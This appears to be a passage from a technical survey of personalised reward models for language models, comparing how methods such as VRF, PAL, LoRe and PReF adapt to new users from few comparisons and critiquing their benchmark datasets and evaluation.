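Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on new PRISM users with one, three, five, seven and nine labelled pairs. Their method, VRF, which uses an encoder to weight shared components, was the most accurate with each number of pairs. Its lead over the closest competitor, PAL, was largest with one pair, at 1.9 percentage points. With all the available pairs, an average of 9.6 per user, VRF scored 61.6% and PAL 60.8%.

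The shrinking lead is consistent with VRF's advantage being its knowledge of the population, which matters most when a user has supplied few pairs. But a single comparison contains very little information about a person, so much of the lead at one pair may come from a better guess about the average user. Measuring accuracy with no pairs, or with a pair from another user, would show how much of it does. The curves also omit PReF, the baseline with an explicit penalty, whose performance Lee and colleagues found unstable. On PersonalLLM and Reddit TL;DR, LoRe and PReF kept improving as users supplied more pairs, but VRF was already ahead with one.

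Lee and colleagues also used the reward models to choose among eight responses from GPT-5 mini, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. VRF did best even for users with only three to five pairs. The test may favour VRF because each of the eight responses followed a style taken from the labels of VRF's components. The paper reports win rates relative to the lowest one, which shows how the methods rank but not whether they chose better responses than a shared reward model would have.

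Cai and colleagues' results with few pairs per user support the argument about priors. All the methods improved as new users supplied more examples. When examples were scarce, VPL and Group Preference Optimization, which pass the examples through a trained network, were more accurate than PAL and LoRe. LoRe improved noticeably only with more examples. MRM was the most accurate throughout.

The two papers report different results for the baselines, though. With all available pairs on PRISM, PAL was 0.7 points more accurate than a shared reward model in Lee and colleagues' experiment and 2.9 points less accurate in Cai and colleagues'. A lead of 1.9 points over PAL is therefore hard to interpret. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, none of the earlier personalised methods beat the shared model on PRISM, so much of the difference between methods there is in how far they fall below it.

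### When some of the answers are wrong

Each mistake matters when a user gives so few answers, but VPL still beat a shared reward when Poddar and colleagues reversed a quarter of the context labels. Longer contexts made VPL more accurate even with that much noise.

More answers from a user reduce the effect of any one wrong answer. Suppose there are two equally common types of user who disagree on every pair, and each answer has a 25% chance of being reversed. Choosing the type that matches the majority of a user's answers gives the wrong type 25% of the time with one answer, 16% with three and 7% with seven. If the chance of reversal is 50%, the error stays at 50% however many answers there are.

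A penalised fit also tolerates some mistaken choices. In the one-component example, reversing two of ten identical choices lowers the weight from 1.63 to 0.90, but its sign is still correct.

Real mistakes may mislead a model more than random reversals do. A user who skims and always picks the longer response makes the same mistake every time, so further answers only make the model more confident in the wrong preference.

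### When the shared components are too alike

A few labels are also more informative when the shared components differ. If every component ranks the same response first, no set of positive weights can represent the opposite preference.

*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) studies this in mixture-of-experts reward models. Such a model has several scoring functions, called experts, and a small network, called a router, that weights them based on the prompt. The reward is again a weighted sum, but the experts are learned from pooled comparisons without user labels. To adapt the model to a user, the developer freezes the experts and updates only the router.

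The researchers compared three versions with the same architecture. One is an ordinary mixture. Another, MiCRo, comes from earlier work and encourages the router to spread weight evenly. Their own sparse version adds three terms to the loss:

- one favours using few experts for each prompt;
- another keeps the use of experts balanced across prompts;
- a third penalises correlation between the experts' reward gaps.

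In a test on one dataset, the average correlation between experts was 0.59 in the ordinary mixture and 0.01 in the sparse one.

The main adaptation test used a dataset in which the preferred response depends on a stated attribute, such as humour or scientific rigour. Each of seven attributes in effect represented a user who cares only about that attribute, with 50 comparisons for adaptation. The table shows preference accuracy in per cent.

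| Reward model | Before adaptation | After 50 comparisons | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture | 43.9 | 53.5 | +9.6 |
| MiCRo | 43.9 | 53.3 | +9.4 |
| Sparse mixture | 46.3 | 72.1 | +25.8 |

The sparse mixture gained 14 points with five comparisons. All three versions began below 50% because several of the attributes often conflict with what most people prefer. The sparse mixture gained most on those attributes. On factual accuracy, where the general preference already worked well, the ordinary mixture finished ahead, with 89.2% against 83.6%.

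Adaptation can also make a model worse. On PersonalLLM, the sparse mixture gained 2.47 points, but the ordinary mixture lost 0.74 and MiCRo lost 0.90. Wang and colleagues attribute these losses to experts whose roles overlap. If the experts are nearly alike, small chance differences in their scores may decide the new weights. In the test with 50 comparisons, adaptation also lowered scores on single attributes. SARM, a baseline that builds its reward from features extracted by a separate network, gained 15.3 points overall but lost 14.6 on factual accuracy.

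Adapting even a few weights to a user may make the model's predictions for that user worse. Testing the model on some of the user's choices that were held out of fitting would reveal this, but when a user has compared only five pairs, all of them are needed for fitting. Shrinking the weights towards their unadapted values is then a more practical protection.

### Choosing informative questions

If people will answer only a few questions, a system can choose the most informative ones. A common measure is information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the user. It equals the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the user's type were known.

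In the running example, asking a new user to choose between a detailed and a concise answer has an information gain of 0.355, which is also how much knowing the user's group lowers the average loss. The total uncertainty about the user's group is 0.673, so one question removes about half of it on average. A question that both groups would answer the same way has a gain of zero, even if both groups answer confidently.

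Poddar and colleagues apply this idea to VPL's encoder. They sample many sets of questions, calculate how much information the answers to each set would provide about z, and ask the user the most informative set. To simplify the calculation, they assume that all combinations of answers are equally likely. In simulated control tasks, policies performed as well with questions chosen this way as with twice as many random questions.

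They suggest the same approach for language models, though it would need an encoder whose spread reliably measures uncertainty, unlike the one they trained on UltraFeedback-P.

PReF instead picks one question at a time and refits the user's weights after each answer. For a pair with component gaps Δ, it measures uncertainty by

√( Δᵀ H⁻¹ Δ ), with H = Σ p(1 − p) Δₛ Δₛᵀ + β I

The sum runs over the comparisons the user has already made, p is the model's predicted probability for each one, and β is the penalty strength. H grows in the directions that earlier comparisons covered, so uncertainty shrinks there.

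Suppose there are two components, detail and formality, β is 1, and the user has made ten identical choices between responses that differ only in detail, by 1. The fitted weight on detail is 1.63 and p is 0.84. Each comparison adds 0.137 to the entry for detail, so the ten together raise it from 1 to 2.37, while the entry for formality stays at 1. The uncertainty is 1/√2.37 = 0.65 for another question about detail and 1 for one about formality, so PReF's next question is about formality.

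To create each question, PReF finds the direction with the greatest uncertainty and has a language model write two responses whose component scores lie on opposite sides of zero along that direction. Shenfeld and colleagues report that 10 to 20 questions are enough to determine a user's weights.

The most uncertain direction depends on the units of the components, which training leaves partly arbitrary. PReF may therefore choose different questions after two equally accurate training runs. The most uncertain direction may also have little effect on the responses this user will receive.

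Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026) address the second problem in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* by weighting errors according to how much they affect the scores of relevant prompts. They use optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics for planning measurements in advance, to choose questions that maximise Fisher information. This measures how precisely the answers would determine the user's weights. They prove that, under mild conditions, more information lowers an upper bound on the error of a penalised fit.

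For a choice between two responses, the information is p(1 − p) times the product of the component gaps, where p is the probability that the user picks the first response. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at even odds and 0.09 at odds of nine to one. The odds are unknown before the first answer, so Schacht and colleagues assume that every option is equally likely. This lets them plan all the questions in advance, and an adaptive version can update the odds after each batch.

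The experiments tested the method on text-to-image generation, with GPT-4.1-mini standing in for users who wanted one of ten styles, such as watercolour or noir. Each question showed four images, so chance accuracy was 25%. With planned questions, accuracy on new choices stayed near 60% at every sample size, while with random questions it fell as the number of answers fell. This supports choosing questions carefully, but even the smallest sample was ten rounds of six questions, and 60 answers is far more than most people would give. The method may need so many because it learns each user's weights without data from other users.

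### Calibration

A system needs reliable probabilities to decide when to ask another question or give a generic response. A model is well calibrated if the choices it predicts with 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies, with predictions grouped into bins by confidence. Lee and colleagues compared VRF with a shared reward model on this measure and on the average Bradley-Terry loss, where lower is better for both.

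| Dataset | Calibration error, shared model | Calibration error, VRF | Loss, shared model | Loss, VRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse | 0.016 | 0.010 | 0.258 | 0.175 |
| PRISM | 0.084 | 0.027 | 0.686 | 0.635 |
| Reddit TL;DR, 100 pairs | 0.135 | 0.076 | 0.757 | 0.686 |
| Reddit TL;DR, 150 pairs | 0.116 | 0.122 | 0.728 | 0.720 |

VRF was better calibrated in three of the four settings. On PRISM, the error fell by 68%.

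The losses on TL;DR are surprisingly high. A model that gave every choice a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.693. The shared model had a higher loss than that with both amounts of data, and so did VRF with 150 pairs per user, even though VRF ranked 62.9% of pairs correctly. The losses were this high because both models were too confident when they were wrong.

The comparison also can't show that a distribution over users calibrates better than a single vector, because VRF differs from the shared model both in being personalised and in how it treats uncertainty. A penalised fit of the weights would be a fairer baseline. Dividing all reward gaps by one constant, chosen on held-out comparisons, might also fix much of the overconfidence without changing any ranking.

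In the cases that Lee and colleagues describe, VRF's uncertainty is lower for users with more data. It was estimated at 0.75 for a PRISM user with three consistent pairs and 0.56 for one with ten varied pairs.

### Storage and updates

Learned user vectors add trainable parameters with each user, while encoders don't. MRM stores only two weights per user, so it still had the fewest parameters at every number of users Cai and colleagues tried.

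Counting only trainable parameters also understates the storage that a system with an encoder needs, because it still has to store each user's comparisons or the resulting vector. For a million users at four bytes per number, storing eight weights per user takes 32 megabytes, and storing a 512-number vector per user takes about two gigabytes. Either fits easily on one server, so storage is rarely a reason to prefer one approach over the other.

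Updating is also simple in both cases. A developer can restart the fit from the old weights, keeping only the component gaps of earlier pairs. VPL's encoder has to process all the pairs together again. VRF needs less computation because its combined mean and variance depend on two running sums in each dimension. The system can add a new pair's contribution to these sums, or subtract an old one if the user deletes that choice.

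Users' tastes also change, but MRM assumes they don't, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. Giving older choices less weight would be easy when fitting a user's vector. If the developer retrains the shared network, old user vectors lose their meaning under either approach, so the system has to keep the comparisons to compute new vectors.

### When a tenth of a second matters

In Lee and colleagues' measurements, computing a new user's weights took 0.2 milliseconds with VPL and 0.6 with VRF, while gradient fitting with PAL, LoRe or PReF took 83 to 114 milliseconds. These times exclude the language model's pass over the user's comparisons, which both approaches need.

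For one user, the difference in speed hardly matters. The system fits the weights once and reuses them until the user makes another choice, and a language model usually takes much longer than a tenth of a second to write a response. Refitting after each of 20 questions would add about two seconds to the whole session. The size of the language model matters more. Moving VRF from a model with 0.6 billion parameters to one with 8 billion made inference on PRISM take almost six times as long and raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points.

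The gap probably also reflects how the researchers implemented the fits. Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss to take larger steps, should fit a logistic regression with eight weights to nine comparisons in well under a millisecond.

Speed matters more when a developer has to update all users at once, for example after retraining the shared network. Lee and colleagues estimate that updating a million users would take about ten minutes with VRF and more than 30 hours with PReF. But PReF fits each user independently, so 20 processors could finish in about an hour and a half.

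Update speed also matters when a system chooses questions by simulating the user's answers. To test 500 candidate pairs, it might compute the user's new vector for both possible answers to each pair, which requires 1,000 updates before the user sees the next question. At a tenth of a second each, the updates would take 100 seconds, while VRF's encoder would need 0.6 seconds. PReF avoids the delay by scoring candidate pairs with an uncertainty formula that doesn't require refitting the weights.

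## Whether the learned structure carries over to new users

More comparisons from a new user bring the fitted user vector closer to the best one the frozen reward model allows. But if nobody in the training data revealed a preference that matters to this user, even the best vector predicts their choices badly. Coverage error is the error that would remain after unlimited comparisons from the new user.

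### A user who cares about a third quality

Suppose a reward model has learned two components, detail and formality, and a new user always picks the funnier response. If humour is unrelated to detail or formality, the best weight on each component is zero, and the model predicts this user's choices no better than chance.

Usually the qualities are related. Say that funny responses tend to be informal, with a correlation of −0.6 between the gaps in humour and formality, and that detail is unrelated to both. The best vector then has a negative weight on formality. If the gaps are normally distributed, always predicting the less formal response is right with probability

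½ + arcsin(0.6) / π = 0.70

Ten comparisons may be enough to find the negative weight, but accuracy won't rise above 70% even with ten thousand. LoRe doesn't allow negative weights, so none of its possible vectors would beat 50%.

If the model computes a user's reward as a weighted sum of components, with no constraint on the weights, it can represent a new user whose reward is a weighted sum of the training users' rewards. It can therefore represent a new user who dislikes jokes even if the training users all like humour equally and differ only on detail. Two components can still capture both qualities, and the new user gets a negative weight on humour. In LoRe, both components would contain the same amount of humour, and because the weights sum to 1, every new user's reward would contain that amount too.

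PAL has a similar limit. According to Bose and colleagues, it is meant to work for unseen users by covering the space of users with prototypes. Each user's ideal point is an average of these prototypes, so PAL can't represent somebody whose ideal point lies outside the region between them.

### How an encoder treats an unfamiliar user

An encoder can also mistake an unfamiliar user for a familiar type. In the running example, 60% of training users like detailed answers, the rest like concise ones, and everybody follows their taste nine times in ten. A new user who chooses by humour picks the detailed answer about half the time. Suppose they happen to pick it six times in ten. An encoder that has learned to apply Bayes' rule to the two groups puts the odds that this user likes detail at

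1.5 × 9² = 121.5 to 1

The model assigns 99% probability to the wrong explanation and a probability of about 0.89 to the user choosing a detailed answer. More comparisons make these probabilities more extreme. When a user makes 100 random choices, one kind of answer typically leads by about ten, which is enough to give odds of billions to one in favor of one explanation.

A fitted weight does better here. Six choices out of ten give a weight of 0.41 and a predicted probability of 0.60, and the probability moves towards 0.50 as choices accumulate. The fitted model can't represent humour either, but its small weight is correct because detail doesn't explain this person's choices. An encoder trained on users with many mixtures of tastes, as in the experiments of Kobalczyk and colleagues, should be less prone to this mistake than one trained on two types of user.

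VRF's formula for the weights has the same weakness, because the weights depend only on how much closer the user is to one preference basis than to another. In the earlier example with bases at 1 and −1, a user with a mean of 5 is far from both. But the squared distances differ by 20, so the second basis gets a weight of only two in a billion, and the user appears to match the first almost perfectly. A developer could use the distances themselves to flag users who are far from every basis.

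To check coverage on PRISM, Lee and colleagues counted how many users had each basis as their main one. The counts were similar for seen and unseen users, so they conclude that the bases generalise. Similar counts show that the two groups of crowdworkers resemble each other, but they don't show that the bases describe either group well, because every user has a main basis, however badly it fits.

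Bose and colleagues attribute VPL's ability to serve new users to the noise in its user vectors, which makes the reward model learn over the whole space of vectors. The noise probably helps with new users whose vectors fall between those of known users, but it contains no information about tastes absent from the training data.

Meta-learning mostly addresses the error caused by scarce feedback. Cai and colleagues argue that scarcity makes models that take the user's data as input fall back on coarse approximations, and makes models with personal parameters overfit. Their learned starting weights help with scarcity but can't supply a missing component. Their extra emphasis on badly served users also affects how the components are trained, so it may improve coverage, but only of tastes that some training users have.

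### How many raters the shared parts need

Barreto and colleagues derive a bound that separates the number of raters, m, from the number of comparisons per rater, n. They assume that the raters are a random sample of the population and cap the loss so that it lies between 0 and 1. For any fixed reward model, the gap between its average loss on the training data and its expected loss over the whole population is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

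(1 / 3m) × [ g + √( g² + 18 g m (W/n + B) ) ], with g = ln(2/δ)

W is the average variance of the loss within one user's comparisons, and B is the variance of users' average losses. Only W is divided by n, so collecting more comparisons per user measures the people in the sample better but doesn't make the sample more representative.

The table gives the bound for δ = 0.05, W = 0.04 and B = 0.01. The two variances are invented.

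| Raters | Comparisons from each | Total comparisons | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.149 |
| 20 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.148 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.030 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.014 |

With 20 raters, even unlimited comparisons barely lower the bound. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comparison comes from a different rater, and it then falls roughly as 1/√m, where m is the number of raters.

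A second result covers a model chosen by training rather than fixed in advance. It bounds the gap between that model's loss and the loss of the best model of the same kind. The bound grows with the logarithm of a measure of how many different models training could choose from. It does not limit the best model's own loss. If the population's tastes need three components and the model has two, adding raters will not make up for the missing component. If everybody has the same preferences, a model that distinguishes users cannot reach a lower loss than one that doesn't, and it generally needs more data.

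One comparison per rater is not enough to train a personalised model, because the model needs some of a person's choices to predict the others. To apply their bound to new users, Barreto and colleagues treat adaptation as part of the model, which takes several comparisons from a user, fits the weights and then predicts another choice. With ten comparisons per person for adaptation and one for prediction, 2,000 comparisons would cover about 180 people.

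The simulations agree with the direction of the upper bound, although the bound doesn't give the actual error. Accuracy on 500 held-out raters rose with the number of raters in training. Models with 32 or 128 components adapted well to a new rater after 30 comparisons, and further comparisons helped only slightly. With at least 32 components, accuracy hardly fell as the raters' tastes became more diverse, although those tastes depended on only 13 properties of the responses.

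### Why the raters have to differ

A thousand raters with the same taste teach a model only that taste. *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 preprint, asks how diverse users must be for efficient learning. It studies a finite, fixed set of users and measures regret, which is how much less a user values the response the model ranks first than the best available one. The analysis assumes that:

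- each user's reward is exactly a weighted sum of J shared components, and choices follow the Bradley-Terry model or its extension to more than two options;
- the possible components and weights form a closed and bounded set, and rewards vary continuously;
- each user's best response beats every other response by at least a fixed margin.

Wrong models are hard to detect when their user vectors are almost correct but their components are wrong enough to cause a certain amount of regret. The paper's diversity condition ensures that users' choices can expose these errors. If λ is a user's true vector and g is the error in the components for some response, the error changes that user's reward by λ · g. The condition requires the average of (λ · g)² over users, prompts and responses to stay above some positive minimum for all such models, however close their user vectors are to the true ones.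 The condition holds if the users' vectors span all J dimensions, because every direction of error then changes somebody's reward.

Under this condition, the paper proves that the total regret of a simple greedy learner never exceeds a constant, no matter how many rounds it runs. The learner repeatedly fits all the data so far and favours responses with high predicted rewards. If the condition fails, the paper shows that worst-case regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds for every learner that keeps each response's probability within a fixed factor of its probability under the original language model. For comparisons collected in advance, the number needed to reduce expected regret to ε grows only as log(1/ε).

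The claim that diversity is necessary looks doubtful because the other assumptions seem to guarantee diversity. An error in the components that changes no user's reward also changes no user's best response, so it causes no regret. Because the set of possible models is closed and bounded, no sequence of wrong models can approach this harmless case while still causing a fixed amount of regret. The lower bound then applies to a situation that the assumptions rule out. The theorem on comparisons collected in advance doesn't list diversity among its assumptions, which fits this reading.

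The paper's simulations also don't test whether users' vectors must span all the components. In the online test, ten users had vectors that spanned all ten components, and total regret rose by less than 1% in the second half of each of three 400,000-round runs. No run used vectors that didn't span the components.

The need for diverse training users is much clearer when the model has to predict the preferences of new users. Suppose that every training user has zero weight on one component of the reward. Replacing this component with any other function, even its own negative, changes none of their rewards, so their comparisons can't determine it. A new user who gives it a large weight would get arbitrary predictions. If the training users' vectors span the space of possible weights, a new user's reward is a weighted sum of the training users' rewards, which the training data can determine.

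### More people or more comparisons per person

Both analyses favour spending a labelling budget on more people, but they differ on which people to add. The bound of Barreto and colleagues assumes a random sample, and random samples often miss rare tastes:

| Raters | Chance of missing a taste held by 5% of people | Chance of missing a taste held by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 200 | 0.004% | 13% |

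Including one such person isn't enough in practice, because ten comparisons among 2,000 have little influence on the shared components. The span condition is either met or not, but real data are finite and noisy, so a taste that few raters have, or that always comes with another taste, can satisfy the condition and still be very hard to learn.

A developer could deliberately recruit people with unusual tastes. The sample would no longer be random, so estimates of average performance across the population would have to give those people less weight. Each person should still label enough pairs, perhaps 10 to 20, to fit their vector and test it on other choices. Beyond that, recruiting another person usually improves the shared components more than collecting more comparisons from the same people.

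Once the components are frozen, only a new user's own comparisons can improve their vector, and data from other people can at most provide a better starting point. If accuracy on a user's held-out choices levels off at a low value, the components may be unable to represent that user's tastes (coverage error), or the user's choices may be inconsistent. Asking the user the same question twice would help distinguish these explanations, since someone with unfamiliar but stable tastes will usually give the same answer both times.

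### VRF's comparison of seen and unseen users

Lee and colleagues compared VRF with a shared reward model and four personalised methods on seen and unseen users. All methods started from Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter language model. Each cell gives preference accuracy in per cent for seen users, unseen users and the average of the two. These accuracies are averaged over five random seeds, which varied the initial weights and the data splits.

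| Method | PersonalLLM, most diverse | PersonalLLM, middle setting | PersonalLLM, least diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained language model | 58.6 / 58.9 / 58.8 | 59.1 / 59.0 / 59.1 | 59.9 / 60.0 / 60.0 |
| Shared reward model | 90.3 / 90.5 / 90.4 | 91.1 / 91.0 / 91.1 | 94.8 / 94.6 / 94.7 |
| VPL | 86.4 / 86.9 / 86.6 | 87.3 / 87.4 / 87.3 | 91.7 / 91.5 / 91.6 |
| PAL | 88.8 / 89.3 / 89.0 | 89.3 / 89.2 / 89.2 | 93.0 / 92.8 / 92.9 |
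| LoRe | 89.4 / 88.6 / 89.0 | 89.6 / 88.7 / 89.2 | 92.7 / 92.5 / 92.6 |
| PReF | 94.4 / 81.1 / 87.7 | 94.0 / 82.4 / 88.2 | 94.3 / 90.4 / 92.3 |
| VRF | 95.6 / 95.1 / 95.3 | 95.5 / 94.7 / 95.1 | 96.8 / 96.4 / 96.6 |

PReF has the largest drop, from 94.4% on seen users to 81.1% on unseen users in the most diverse setting. Poor coverage of unseen users' preferences is probably not the cause. Seen and unseen users come from the same random process, and in this setting most of a user's weight tends to fall on one of ten underlying reward models. With 1,000 seen users, about 100 should favour each of the ten. PReF's accuracy on seen users also shows that its components can represent such people.

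Seen users had 45 labelled pairs each and unseen users had nine, so PReF's drop more likely comes from fitting weights to too few comparisons, perhaps with too weak a penalty.

A method's gain over the shared reward model on unseen users is a better measure of transfer than its drop from seen to unseen users. VPL, PAL and LoRe drop by at most 0.9 percentage points, but the shared model also drops very little, because it treats all users alike. In the most diverse setting, VRF scores 4.6 points above the shared model on unseen users, though these simulated users fit its weighted sum by construction. PAL scores 1.2 points below the shared model, LoRe 1.9, VPL 3.6 and PReF 9.4.

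The differences are smaller with real people:

| Method | Reddit TL;DR, 150 pairs per seen user | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained language model | 51.9 / 51.8 / 51.8 | 54.7 / 54.9 / 54.8 |
| Shared reward model | 61.5 / 60.4 / 60.9 | 60.0 / 60.2 / 60.1 |
| VPL | 58.7 / 56.7 / 57.7 | 59.6 / 58.8 / 59.2 |
| PAL | 61.7 / 60.6 / 61.2 | 60.8 / 60.8 / 60.8 |
| LoRe | 62.3 / 61.0 / 61.7 | 60.4 / 59.7 / 60.0 |
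| VRF | 63.3 / 62.4 / 62.9 | 62.1 / 61.6 / 61.8 |

On PRISM, only 2.6 points separate the best and worst trained methods overall. VRF leads PAL by 0.8 points on unseen users, but the standard deviations across seeds are 0.5 and 0.9 points, so their order is uncertain. On TL;DR, with 100 pairs per seen user, VRF again had the highest accuracy on unseen users, ahead of LoRe (61.0%), PAL (59.1%), the shared model (59.0%) and VPL (57.5%).

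On TL;DR, the personalised methods lose only 0.9 to 2.0 points on unseen users, and the shared model loses 1.1. The bound of Barreto and colleagues would predict poor transfer here, because TL;DR has only 20 seen users. The annotators followed the same rubric, so a small sample may represent them well. Alternatively, the methods may have learned too little about individual users for performance to drop much on new ones.

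### Results reported by the methods' own developers

Lee and colleagues ran all the baselines themselves. They tuned each one according to its original protocol, but developers of a new method have less reason to optimize competing methods than their own.

LoRe clearly outperformed a shared model on PersonalLLM and PRISM in tests by its developers, Bose and colleagues, but had no lead in Lee and colleagues' versions of those tests. Because the result depends so much on the set-up, the benefit to new users isn't well established.

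In Shenfeld and colleagues' test, PReF improved as new simulated users gave more answers, which is consistent with the explanation that it had difficulty in Lee and colleagues' test because it had too few labels. Shenfeld and colleagues' human volunteers were also new users, and they preferred the adapted responses. This is some evidence that components learned from simulated people can carry over to real ones.

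PAL provides less to compare, because on TL;DR its extra prototypes hardly helped even seen users, which left little personal structure to transfer.

Among the other methods, Choi and colleagues' graph lost only one point on unseen users whose tastes matched those of many training users. Nam and colleagues' summaries did poorly on unseen PRISM users.

### Leaving out a kind of user

Most of these tests hold out users at random, so the training data nearly always include similar users. To measure coverage error, a test has to hold out every user with a particular kind of preference.

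Barreto and colleagues came closest to this with a test that used existing reward models as the users, eight on UltraFeedback and ten on PersonalLLM. Each time, they trained on the choices of all but one reward model and adapted to the remaining one with 50 comparisons. Because the reward models agree on many pairs, the researchers kept only examples on which at least three disagreed with the majority. In most cases, their reward-feature model matched or clearly beat both a shared model and a shared model with a refitted final layer.

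Components learned from some users can therefore help with a user who isn't identical to any of them. But each of these reward models reflects the average preferences of many people, and the one left out may have been quite similar to the others. Barreto and colleagues expect a larger advantage with individual people, whose tastes vary more. Personalisation could then help more, but a new user's tastes would also be more likely to lie outside what the components can represent.

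In Nam and colleagues' harder variant of Pets, users who prefer birds or rabbits appear only at test time. VPL did worse than chance on it, presumably because its reward model was not trained on any such users and so had not learned how to use their vectors.

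## What the test datasets show about personalisation

A personalised reward model can beat a shared one without having learned much about individual people. The simulated users in a test dataset may follow the same kind of formula that the method fits, or the personalised model may have learned everyone's common preferences better.

### How a simulation can favour a method

PersonalLLM scores responses for each simulated user with a weighted sum of ten reward models, which is the form reward factorisation assumes. Lee and colleagues also draw the ten weights from a Dirichlet distribution, so the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, as LoRe, PAL and VRF require. A model whose ten components matched the ten reward models could therefore represent every simulated user exactly. The constraint on the weights doesn't limit the model here, because no simulated user can prefer a response that all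 ten reward models score lower, though real people might.

More diversity in PersonalLLM means more sharply separated groups of users, so a method can do well by working out which group a user belongs to. The sum of a user's squared weights measures how concentrated the weights are. It is 1 if a single reward model has all the weight and 0.10 if all ten have equal weight. Its expected value is 0.99 in the most diverse setting, 0.92 in the middle one and 0.55 in the least diverse one. In the first two settings, the users are close to ten separate types. Even in the third, which Lee and colleagues call "near uniform", a typical user's weights are about as concentrated as an even split between two reward models.

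UltraFeedback-P goes further in this direction, since each user belongs to one of two or four fixed types. An encoder only has to identify the user's type, and the reward model can learn a separate ranking for each. No user falls between two types, so the dataset doesn't test whether a method can represent one who does. A method that fits continuous weights therefore has no advantage, and with few labels it may do worse, because it has to estimate several numbers while the encoder only has to choose among a few known types.

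Other simulations also favour particular methods. Barreto and colleagues simulate raters who like or dislike each of 13 measured properties, which suits a weighted sum with positive or negative weights. Simulated users who want moderate formality would suit PAL's ideal points. A fairer comparison would test each method on several kinds of simulated user, including some that its own formula can't represent.

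The choice of test pairs matters at least as much as the choice of users. Suppose that a share d of the pairs divides users evenly, that a shared model is right on half of those pairs, and that it is right with probability a on the rest. If a perfectly personalised model is right with probability a on every pair, its gain is

d × (a − 0.5)

When *a* = 0.95, the gain is 4.5 percentage points if users disagree on a tenth of the pairs and 45 points if they disagree on all of them, even though their tastes are equally strong in both cases.

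Shared reward models have scored very differently on two datasets called PersonalLLM. Lee and colleagues' model was 90.4% accurate in the most diverse setting, while the one in Wang and colleagues' tests of P-TTT was 48.8% accurate. Most of Lee and colleagues' pairs probably have one answer that nearly everybody prefers, while Wang and colleagues' pairs must divide users much more evenly. An accuracy of 61% would therefore be poor on Lee and colleagues' version but clearly good on Wang and colleagues'.

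### What a fixed pool of questions leaves untested

When the comparisons that identify a user come from a small fixed pool, as in Wang and colleagues' tests, the test prompts are new but the questions used to learn about the user aren't.

An encoder could do well on such a test with little more than a lookup table. It would store one number for each pair in the pool, indicating which type of user tends to pick the first response. To infer a user's type, it would add or subtract these numbers according to the user's answers. This would reliably identify types seen in training, but the encoder could not use a comparison from outside the pool to infer the user's type.

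That isn't enough for a system meant to learn from ordinary conversations, where nearly every comparison is new. To measure how much a method depends on the pool of pairs, a developer could swap in 100 new pairs at test time, keep the same users and see how far accuracy falls.

The lookup table would also pass Wang and colleagues' test of reversing the labels, so that test doesn't answer this question. Their PersonalLLM scores combine 1,000 cases from training users with 1,000 from 20 unseen users, so they don't show how much accuracy depends on whether the user was in the training data.

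### The ceiling on accuracy with real people

Simulated users in PersonalLLM and UltraFeedback-P always choose by the same rule, so a good enough model could reach 100% accuracy. Real people sometimes change their minds or click carelessly. If a person would pick the first response 70% of the time, no model can predict that choice with more than 70% accuracy.

Asking people the same question twice gives a range for this ceiling. Let s be the share of repeated questions on which users give the same answer both times. If the two answers are independent, the highest possible accuracy lies between

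s and ½ × (1 + √(2s − 1))

When s is 70%, the ceiling ranges from 70%, if users are certain about 40% of pairs and choose at random on the others, to 82%, if they choose their favoured response with the same probability on every pair.

The accuracy ceiling affects how to interpret results on real choices. On PRISM, Lee and colleagues' shared reward model reached 60.1% and VRF reached 61.8%. That improvement is about a third of the possible gain if the ceiling is 65%, but less than a tenth if it is 80%. Accuracy alone can't show whether the remaining errors come from a poor model or from inconsistent people.

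PRISM has many people but few comparisons from each, while Reddit TL;DR has the reverse. In Lee and colleagues' evaluation, unseen PRISM users have about nine test comparisons each, so one user's measured accuracy has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. The average over 623 people is far more precise, but it is hard to tell from the data which of them personalisation helped.

TL;DR has the reverse problem. Each of the 20 unseen annotators has more than 1,100 test comparisons, enough to measure the model's accuracy on that person very well, but there are only 20 of them. If the benefit of personalisation varied between annotators with a standard deviation of three points, the average benefit would have a standard error of about 0.7 points, however many summaries each annotator judged. The annotators also shared a rubric, so they are a poor guide to how much ordinary readers differ.

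### When topic looks like taste

PRISM participants held their own conversations, so they mostly judged responses to different prompts. A user vector can therefore improve predictions by encoding what a user talks about, even if all users have the same preferences.

Suppose one user asks only about religion and another only about recipes, and the two topics are equally common. Everybody prefers the cautious answer to a religious question 80% of the time and the direct answer to a recipe question 80% of the time. A shared reward with one fixed weight on caution predicts 50% of choices correctly, and a separate weight for each user raises this to 80%. The users' vectors differ because of their topics, and their choices would reverse if they exchanged topics, even though the vectors seem to show that one person likes caution and the other likes directness.

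The higher accuracy is real and may be useful as long as people keep to their usual topics. But a shared model that weighted caution according to the prompt would do equally well without any information about the user. Part of a personalised model's gain on PRISM could therefore come from weaknesses in the shared model it is compared with.

The remedy is to have different people judge the same responses. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* gives another reason to do this in simulations. If a developer writes separate responses for each simulated user and records that users prefer their own, a shared model can predict the choices by detecting which responses were written to suit somebody, without any information about who is choosing. The researchers therefore had all their simulated users judge the same pool of responses.

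They also kept whole prompts out of training, because a model trained on a response may have learned that the response usually wins. An untrained baseline lacks this information, so testing on responses seen in training would favour the trained model.

### Reward Basis Decomposition

The method in that paper, Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), measures how much of a personalised model's accuracy comes from what is personal. It writes each user's weights as

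w_user = w̄ + δ

where w̄ is the same for everyone and δ is that user's deviation from it. As in LoRe, the weights apply to shared directions in the embedding space of a frozen reward model, but they can be negative. After training, the researchers set every δ to zero and measure accuracy again. The difference is what the model gains from knowing the user, and no separately trained baseline is needed.

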